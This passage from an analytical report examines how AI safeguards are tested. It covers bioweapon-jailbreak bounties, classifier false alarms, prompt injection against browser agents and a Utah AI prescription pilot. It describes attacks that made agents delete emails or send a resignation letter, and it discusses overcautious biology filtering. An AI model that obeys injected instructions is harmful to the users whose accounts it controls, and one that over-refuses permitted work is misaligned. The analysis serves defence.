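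If the probe's score is high, the system passes the exchange to a larger classifier instead of refusing outright. It then bases the decision on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The researchers found that the probe's errors were more independent of a classifier's than two classifiers' errors were of each other. Similarly, Yang's fixed rules complemented an LLM judge better than a second judge did.

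The researchers compared four designs. In their results, a serious vulnerability is an attack that succeeds on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
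| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly costs much less. It also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but it is less certain that it resists attacks better. If it were no better than the first design, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. If it were only as good as the third design, that chance would be about 48%. The contests also had different questions and payment rules. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final design, but they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, less than half the effort spent on the original bounty.

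### False alarms at scale

Cunningham and colleagues measured false alarms for the final design in a shadow test on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

Even a low false alarm rate can block many harmless requests in a popular product. With 10 million harmless requests a day, a rate of 0.38% would block 38,000, and a rate of 0.05% would block 5,000. The two-stage design helps because a first-stage alarm doesn't block the request. The probe would send about 550,000 of these requests a day to the second stage, which would clear more than 99% of them.

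Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. That comparison favors the newer design, because the older figure was a share of conversations and the newer one a share of requests, and one conversation can contain many requests. In the paper's comparison of designs, the separate filters refused 0.073% of live requests, so the final design cut refusals by about a third, though it refused slightly more than the two designs in between.

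Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the shadow test counted every flag, including any for real attempts to get weapons information. The actual false alarm rate is therefore lower, though probably only slightly, because such attempts are rare. Their rarity also makes a single flag weak evidence of a harmful request. If 100 harmful requests arrived each day alongside the 10 million harmless ones, and the filter caught 95 of them, only about 1 flag in 54 would be correct. That may be enough to justify blocking a single answer, but not closing the user's account.

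The shadow test could not measure misses, because nobody knew how many harmful requests had passed unnoticed. The bounties give some evidence on misses, but it comes from people who were trying much harder than the average user to get past the filters.

The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are blocked most often. If scientists at work sent 10,000 of the 10 million requests and received half of the 5,000 false alarms, the filter would block a quarter of their requests but only 0.025% of everyone else's. The real split is unknown, but scientific requests fairly clearly draw more false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

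### The cost to biologists

This downside grew sharply when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 but has stricter safety layers for general release. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups do harm.

Anthropic was no longer confident that a narrow filter would be enough, so it extended the filters to most requests about biology and chemistry. When a filter triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the system tells the user. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. That figure covers all users and all of Fable 5's filters, including those against hacking, so it gives a biologist little idea of how often to expect a switch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi called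 the range of diverted biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately set a wide safety margin, a band of very likely harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while staff refined the filter. Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, took advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, these changes cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

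Anthropic also checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests and advanced research questions, but it published no miss rate, so readers cannot tell whether the drop in false alarms came with a loss of protection. A filter can produce fewer false alarms because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or because it has become more lenient. Miss rates on the same set of attacks before and after the change would help to show which was the case.

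Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The company offers exemptions for that work through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets vetted professionals use Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, reports that the first participants have joined, in partnership with the US government, but that access is so far limited to US organisations. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for selected institutions, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

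Exemptions from the filter make protection depend partly on how users are vetted. Someone who steals a vetted account gets the wider access, which remains unavailable to a student or a scientist in a country outside the scheme. An end-to-end test of the exempted product would therefore have to include false applications and stolen accounts as well as jailbreaks.

### What a bounty shows about determined attackers

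People who take part in a bounty may differ greatly from people who want a weapon. Anthropic selected its first participants partly for their ethical judgement and paid them as soon as they got half the detail an unprotected model would give, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger. A state weapons programme could spend far more than $15,000 and would not report what it found. Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and according to the US radio station WDBO, the cases included attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons.

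There is also direct evidence that a bounty without a winner can mislead. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design that had no probe, but expert testers outside the bounty did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The UK's AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Anthropic replies that the contests were in some ways easier than a real attack. A grader told participants which answers were good enough, whereas a criminal might have to test instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the whole week of the public demonstration. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the filters and correct weaknesses once they were known. Its February 2026 risk report lists several layers around the filters, including offline monitoring, access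 controls and rapid response.

The aim, on this view, is to make attacks slow enough to detect. AISI's results give this some support. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to the UK government. That would discourage a casual user, but a well-funded group could easily spend that long. Stopping such a group would then depend mostly on monitoring, which the bounties did not test.

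Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Since the two results differ so much, an attacker who keeps looking may find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the goal of the first bounty. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simple model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

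This model fits novices much better than experts. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and the ten-step calculation also assumes that the attacker needs the AI for every step. A trained team stuck on only two steps would have a 36% chance of getting both answers, and it could judge their quality without a grader. Since Anthropic now worries about well-resourced groups as well as novices, partial jailbreaks deserve more weight than the first bounty gave them. For its hacking filters, Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by severity instead of treating only universal ones as failures.

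### Traffic that bypassed the filters

None of these tests covers requests that never reach the filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had hired them, often without checks that could have stopped a would-be attacker.

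The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the lack of alarms could have looked like a lack of attacks. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in that period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

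Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said that finding this gap made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about. A much simpler test than a bounty could have found this gap. Staff could have taken a prompt that the filters were known to block, sent it through every route to the model, and checked that the system stopped it and recorded the attempt.

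## A browser agent released first to 1,000 users

Anthropic's weapons filters check text and can cut off an answer partway through, but a browser agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. It reads web pages and clicks and types in them, using accounts its user is logged in to, so its failures include deleting emails and forwarding contracts. The attacker is usually a stranger who has left a prompt injection where the agent will read it.

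Anthropic says browsing increases this risk because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an injection, and because an agent that fills in forms, presses buttons and downloads files gives an attacker many ways to do damage. Testers therefore need to check what happened to the mailbox or the account, as well as what the agent wrote. In Singapore's trial on government websites, the agent sometimes treated text on a page as an instruction, which is the mistake these attacks exploit.

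### The layers in Claude for Chrome

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released Claude for Chrome (now Claude in Chrome), an extension that lets its models operate the Chrome browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) and its later posts describe these layers:

- Site permissions let the user grant or withdraw access to each website.
- Confirmations make Claude ask before risky actions, such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data.
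- Blocks keep Claude off some kinds of site. At launch these included financial services, adult content and pirated content.
- The system prompt tells Claude how to handle sensitive data and requests for sensitive actions.
- Classifiers look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.
- In training, Anthropic shows the model injections in simulated web pages and rewards it for refusing to follow them.

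Most of these layers are horizontal, because they work the same way on a shopping site and a hospital rota. The block on financial sites is vertical, and so is a later rule for organisations that handle American health records. That rule keeps the extension off until an administrator turns it on and chooses which sites it may open. A confirmation before a purchase is harder to classify, because it covers only one kind of action but applies on any site.

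Site permissions leave a gap because a trusted site can display text written by a stranger. A user would have good reason to give Claude access to their mailbox, for example. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email claiming to come from the employer's security team asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. With the new safeguards on, Claude identified the email as a likely phishing attempt and did not delete the messages.

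### What Anthropic measured before the pilot

Anthropic's main test had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. A second set of tests covered four types of attack specific to browsers, such as text that an agent reads but a person would not see. The safeguards reduced the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%.

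The zero offers limited reassurance because the second set may have been small. Anthropic doesn't give its size, but 5 successes in 14 attempts would come to 35.7%, so there could have been as few as 14 attempts. In that case, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 19%.

Anthropic ran all these tests in autonomous mode, an optional setting in which Claude asks for approval less often. The results therefore exclude most of the protection that confirmations might give and don't measure how well users work as a safety layer.

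A success rate of one in nine is high for a product that works inside people's own accounts, and Anthropic limited the first release to 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its paid plans. It wanted trusted testers who had no safety-critical or sensitive set-ups, and advised them to start with familiar sites and avoid financial, legal and medical ones. It hoped to learn what people ask a browser agent to do, which sites they visit and what malicious content looks like in practice, none of which it could invent internally.

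### What 1,000 users could reveal

If none of the 1,000 users had come to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. This estimate is reasonable for accidents, such as Claude sending a message to the wrong person, but poor for attacks, because attackers choose when to act and have little reason to prepare an attack on 1,000 people scattered across the web.

The pilot would probably have missed even an attack that was already in place. If one user in 10,000 visits a malicious page, and the attack on it works 11.2% of the time, the chance of even one victim among 1,000 users is about 1%. By March 2026 the extension had over 3 million users, according to the security firm Koi Security. With that many users, the same page would have about 34 victims. If better safeguards cut the success rate to 0.3%, there would still be about one, and the larger number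 of users would give attackers more reason to build such pages and adapt them until they worked.

Testers who followed Anthropic's advice to start with trusted sites would also have encountered fewer attacks than the general public. They might not have noticed if the agent had copied a private email. A small pilot is much better for finding frequent problems than rare or hidden ones. Frequent problems include false alarms, confusing permission requests and tasks that people abandon halfway.

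### Wider access and harder tests

Anthropic expanded access quickly. The 2025 dates come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), and the final row comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

| Date | Who could use it | Attack success rate announced, with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | No new figure |
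| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | No new figure |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, as a beta | No new figure |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, as a general release | 0% (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), 0.3% (Fable 5) |

Anthropic let the agent do more on its own while the number of users was growing. From 16 September, Claude could continue a long task after the user switched to another tab. From November, users could schedule tasks and approve a whole plan at once. Anthropic also changed the default model twice in the autumn. If attacks had become more common, Anthropic would have struggled to tell whether the new users, the new features or the new model was responsible.

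The rates in the table come from three different tests, so they can't be read as steady progress. In November 2025, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each simulated environment. Anthropic's newest models later stopped every attack in its original evaluation, so the company switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. These new attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, compared with the 1.4% announced that month.

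The safeguards had lost most of their effect. They cut Opus 4.5's rate from 8.0% to 1.4% against the November attacks, but only from 17.6% to 16.7% against the newer ones. The launch safeguards had also become less effective. They halved the success rate in August, but against the November attacks they cut the older Sonnet 4's rate only from 13.8% to 10.7%. The comparisons aren't exact, because Anthropic also changed its grading and let the model reason for longer. Still, they suggest that today's 0% success rate could be much higher against next year's attacks.

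The attack success rate for a single model depends heavily on who is attacking and how. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a one-week bug bounty in which 0.19% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 without the product's extra safeguards. The bounty covered coding, software tools and general computer use, and it counted every valid attempt. The professionals' selected browser attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against the same model without safeguards.

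### The check on Claude's actions

The general release relies on two automated layers around the model. Probes scan each page or email for injections before Claude acts on it, and warn Claude if they find one. A classifier then compares Claude's next action with the user's original request and blocks the action if the two don't match. Together they make up auto mode, which lets Claude work without asking about every step.

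Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a test of auto mode in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. For Opus 4.8, auto mode cut the success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. For Opus 5, it cut the rate from 3.7% to zero.

Those 1,290 attempts provide much less evidence than 1,290 independent trials would. Without safeguards, Opus 5 failed about 48 times, all in 11 of the scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, the failures would have been spread over about 40 scenarios. Treating the test as 129 trials is safer, and a clean result would then still be consistent with a weakness in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. Treating every attempt as a separate trial would give a bound one-tenth as large.

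Anthropic says the probes and the classifier fail independently, since the probes examine what comes in and the classifier examines what goes out. That is plausible, but the system card gives browser results only with both layers on or both off, so those results don't test the claim. In a related test of general computer use, probes alone cut Opus 4.8's rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%. The classifier may therefore provide most of the protection in the browser.

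A perfect combined score can also hide how much a product depends on its outer layers. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against either Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. Without it, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. If someone found a way around auto mode, Mythos 5 users would be in much more danger than Sonnet 5 users.

### What live use contributed

Live traffic let Anthropic measure false alarms, which its attack tests could not do. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that updated safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. In its tests with Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded 0.08% of the time with the new safeguards and 0.03% with the old ones, or roughly three successes versus one in nearly 3,900 attempts each. That gap could easily be chance, but two older models also did slightly worse with the new safeguards. Anthropic probably accepted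 a few more successful attacks in return for far fewer false alarms.

Anthropic also adds attacks it finds through real-world monitoring to the library it uses for training. In its launch posts, it doesn't say how many attacks pilot users encountered or trace any particular safety change to a user's report. The only change it clearly attributes to user demand in those posts is a link to Claude Code, which it calls the most requested feature.

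Claude could not open financial sites at launch, but it now asks for permission before opening them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. It still may not trade shares. Anthropic hasn't explained what evidence led it to relax the block, which was the clearest vertical layer in the original product.

### Flaws outside the injection tests

In March 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw that Koi Security had found in the extension. Any website could have sent Claude instructions that appeared to come from the user, without the user clicking anything. The extension trusted messages from too many web addresses, and a component hosted at one of them had its own flaw.

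A second flaw became public in May. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* describes how other browser extensions could give Claude commands. LayerX, the security company that reported the flaw, found that even an extension with no special permissions could do this, and that Anthropic's first fix was partial. LayerX sells security products and so benefits from attention to such flaws, but Anthropic had told LayerX that it already knew of the problem. In July, Malwarebytes was still warning users about the flaw in *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026).

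Anthropic's injection tests would not have revealed either flaw, because they put malicious text in web content and measure whether Claude obeys it. With both flaws, the commands arrived as if the user had typed them. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request would help little against a forged request, since the harmful action would match it. An end-to-end test of a browser agent therefore needs conventional security testing of the extension's code, including checks on who can send it commands.

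### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Its safeguards included a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts and another that requires the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites. Fortune (2025) reported within days that users were sharing successful prompt injections. In one demonstration, the agent could replace the user's clipboard with a malicious link without detecting the change. The harm would come when the user pasted the link, so a test that ended when the agent finished its task might have recorded no damage.

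OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an LLM that the company trained to find such attacks against its browser agent. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them. It revises its attempt several times before submitting a final version.

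In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used attacks from this system to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users along with stronger surrounding safeguards. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the update made the browser.

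The two companies differ on how far to trust automated attackers. OpenAI's attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers were consistently better at finding creative attacks. Its later results support this, since the professionals' attacks often got past safeguards that had stopped nearly all the automated ones. It makes sense to use both, since each seems to find attacks that the other misses.

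In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) again said he expects that the idea of such an extension is "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". The 2026 test results count against the strongest form of that view, at least for attacks that testers already know. But OpenAI also considers prompt injection unlikely to be fully solved, so the disagreement is largely about how much remaining risk is acceptable. An attack success rate that is tolerable for an agent that compares hotel prices may be far too high for one that reads a lawyer's email.

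### Approving without reading

Confirmations are supposed to limit that remaining risk, but they work only if people read them. Suppose a user gets 50 requests a day, and one in 10,000 results from an attack. The user would see a harmful request about once in 200 days and would be right to approve all the others. Such users have little reason to keep reading closely, a problem known as confirmation fatigue or approval fatigue.

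Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* gives a figure for how often users approve requests without reading them. OpenAI's advice to check each confirmation carefully is sound, but it isn't evidence that users do so. Its resignation example shows why the wording of a request matters. A user who expects the agent to handle an out-of-office message might well approve a request to send an email without checking the recipient.

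Anthropic has responded by having Claude ask for approval less often. In manual mode, Claude proposes a plan for the user to approve, then asks again before sensitive steps or anything outside the plan. Auto mode, now the default in the extension's side panel, interrupts users only when something needs their decision. A third mode skips both approvals and the automatic check on actions, and the 0% results don't apply to people who choose it.

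Replacing the user with a classifier may well make routine steps safer. In the test with Opus 4.8, auto mode stopped all but about one in 400 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A person who approved one harmful request in 50 without reading it would do worse. However, the classifier has only the users' words, while users know what they meant to ask for, so they could catch some errors it misses if approval requests are rare enough to hold their attention.

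That is a good argument for keeping confirmations for costly or irreversible actions. Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about which actions those are. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says Claude asks before making a purchase, but the permissions guide lists purchases among the actions Claude is never allowed to take.

Developers could measure approval fatigue during a pilot. They could record how quickly people click "allow", since someone who clicks within half a second can't have read a paragraph-long request. With participants' consent, they could also insert an occasional harmless request unrelated to the task, such as opening a weather page, and count how many people approve it. A thousand users would be plenty for this, because the behaviour is probably common and can be measured without a real attack.

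## AI prescription renewals in Utah, with doctors' review withdrawn in stages

In Utah, licensed doctors approve the decisions of an AI that renews prescriptions, whereas Claude's browser extension relies on ordinary users to approve risky actions. The plan is for the doctors to check fewer decisions as the pilot goes on. The AI belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and arranges video visits with doctors. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can try out an AI product. Unlike the MHRA's AI Airlock, this regulatory sandbox lets a product's decisions affect real patients.

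### What the agreement allows

Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties had signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its heading. Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a patient's treatment.

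In Utah, licensed clinicians normally decide whether to renew a prescription. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not penalise the company for letting an unlicensed AI decide, or a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The state also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Federal law still applies in full, as do the state's privacy and cybersecurity laws. The office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

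The agreement covers 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

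The last exclusion is less strict than its wording suggests. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, even though the memorandum cites it as an example of a drug for which recent kidney tests matter.

Suppose a man wants to renew his prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner. The process would run as follows:

1. He creates an account, acknowledges that he is dealing with an AI, and proves his identity through an outside service.
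2. He photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name to his identity and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
4. The AI asks about his condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
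5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It should pass on complicated cases, conflicting answers and signs of complications.
6. The pharmacy receives a renewal labelled as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The man can also ask for a doctor at any point. Most of these safety layers are vertical, since the drug list, the medical questions and the pharmacist's check would make no sense in another field, but the identity check is horizontal.

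### How the doctors withdraw

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as doctors reviewing a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check than the agreement requires.

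Doctronic must measure how often the AI approves requests and how often doctors agree with it. In phase two, the company must also track how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. State officials say the AI must show consistent safety before phase two can begin. Because the agreement sets no passing mark for any of these measures, officials will have to decide what counts as safe after seeing the results.

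Phase one resembles a shadow test, because the AI's recommendation takes effect only if a doctor agrees. It can show which renewals a doctor would have stopped. However, if no patient is harmed in this phase, that result will reflect both the AI's recommendations and the doctors' review, and by phase three doctors will not review 90–95% of renewals.

### What 250 patients can show

If doctors find no serious errors among the first 250 patients, counting one renewal each, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, which would mean up to 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The real number may be far lower, but 250 patients are too few to show that. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, doctors would have about a 78% chance of seeing none in phase one, and 100,000 renewals would contain about 100.

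If doctors found no errors in phase two, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.24%, or 240 errors in 100,000 renewals. But in that phase, a doctor who spots an error may be too late to stop the patient from taking the drug.

The sampling in phase three is better for measuring errors than for preventing them. With 100,000 renewals a year, doctors would review a 5% sample of 5,000, and if they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.06%. But if the 100,000 renewals contained 100 serious errors, the doctors would see only about five of them.

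These figures are averages across very different drugs. The first 250 patients average little more than one per drug on the list. If ten of them take blood thinners and all ten renewals are correct, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%, however many renewals of vitamins and allergy tablets are also correct.

### Why agreement is not the same as safety

The calculations also assume that the reviewing doctor recognises every serious error. Suppose the man on apixaban has developed kidney disease since his last blood test and doesn't know it. The right dose of apixaban depends partly on kidney function, so his old dose may now be too high. The AI has only his answers and the dispensing record. A doctor reviewing the same information may well approve the renewal, and Doctronic would record this as agreement.

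If the man has a serious bleed six weeks later, he will go to a hospital, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The agreement requires the company to report only the patient harm it becomes aware of. Comparing the renewals with hospital records could reveal such cases.

Agreement may also be high because the doctor has already seen the AI's recommendation. The measure would be fairer if some doctors decided before seeing it. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote in a June letter that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently across real patient populations.

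In ordinary care, not every renewal gets a full review either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its memorandum that clinicians often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a doctor's authorisation. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and some of them may run out of medicine if they can't get an AI renewal.

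The memorandum acknowledges the limits of this comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing information also matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

### Results from the first five months

Utah published results in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

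Out of 100 typical requests, doctors would agree with the AI's decision in about 85. They would want more information before approving about six of its renewals, and would consider about nine of its referrals unnecessary.

Fierce Healthcare reports a higher figure: either the first doctor or a second one found 97% of recommended renewals appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this method can correct a first doctor who was too strict but not one who was too lenient, and it can only raise the agreement rate. For the remaining 3%, neither doctor was satisfied with the information the AI had gathered, but this is not a rate of harm.

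The doctors work with Doctronic, so they are not independent judges of its product. Neither news account gives the number of cases, so readers cannot tell how precise the percentages are. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, either because it had not yet reached 250 patients or because the state had chosen to keep it there longer.

After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the disagreements it had reported. The office had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases, so it did not yet have robust evidence of them.

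Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many patients returning for a second or third prescription. That is a good sign that the service is convenient, but patients cannot easily tell whether a renewal was medically sound. Repeat renewals also add less evidence than renewals for new patients.

His co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more requests now that doctors had judged some of its referrals too cautious. Tuning would reduce unnecessary referrals, but the AI might then approve renewals that the tested version would have sent to a doctor. The state welcomed the system's caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it.

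### The earlier comparison with clinicians

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. Both of the company's co-founders were among the study's authors. According to the agreement, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, its treatment plan matched in 99.2%, and there were no hallucinations. Experts reviewed cases in which the diagnoses differed and preferred the AI's in 36.1% of them.

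The gap between the first two figures suggests that treatment plans can match even when the AI and the clinician disagree about the diagnosis. That may be harmless if two infections call for the same advice, but it makes the 99.2% match in treatment plans a rather lenient measure of accuracy. Zero hallucinations in 500 visits would also be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%.

The study's finding that the AI matched urgent-care clinicians is only indirect evidence that it can renew long-term prescriptions safely. Urgent-care patients usually have a new complaint that they can describe. A renewal may be dangerous because of something the patient cannot feel, such as falling kidney function, or because another doctor has recently stopped a drug.

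### Testing by attackers

An outside red team found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's AI. The state replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed rules prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. The second point is stronger, because a user who manipulates the chatbot is not typical, while a fixed drug list does not depend on the chatbot's output. The list can fail differently from the chatbot, much as Yang's fixed rules did.

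A successful attack on a chatbot shows a weakness in one part of the system, but it doesn't show that a pharmacy would dispense the drug. In an end-to-end test, testers would submit a false identity, an altered photograph of a pill bottle and untrue answers, then check whether a renewal reached a test pharmacy.

Excluding opioids removes much of the incentive for such attacks, but some patients have other reasons to mislead the system. Someone who badly wants to stay on a drug might deny having side effects. This takes no technical skill, and a red team that looks only for jailbreaks would miss it.

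### Doctors' objections and the state's changes

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board advises the state on licensing doctors, and it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient's dose may need adjusting or the drug may no longer work.

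The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that doctors were still checking every renewal. Pavelle said the company was following the process as designed, according to News From The States.

The state's answer was reasonable for phase one, but it did not settle whether doctors should ever stop checking renewals, which was other critics' main concern. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become episodic instead of continuous. The American Medical Association holds that AI should support physicians rather than replace them, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

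The pilot continued, with changes. In its memorandum of 6 May, the office recommended several new conditions:

- Doctronic should encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video visit, and record the reason if they decline. The office decided against making this compulsory because it would exclude some patients with no regular doctor.
- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, should come off the list.
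- Before renewing apixaban or two similar drugs, the AI should ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and certain other medicines. Any worrying answer should send the case to a doctor.
- Patients on these drugs should get only 30 days' supply at first, see a doctor at about day 90, and have current laboratory results on file.

The state later told the board that it had removed one drug, clarified the process for others and arranged outside validation of Doctronic's data, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. It had also begun an independent evaluation.

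These changes seem sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the office's reason for not requiring health records. The office reasoned that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, but apixaban is surely one of those drugs if it needs current laboratory results.

Public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards prompted the new rules for specific drugs. Flecainide had passed the expert review before launch. A larger pilot might eventually have exposed the same risk when a patient was injured, so in this case reading the drug list closely was faster and safer than waiting for data.

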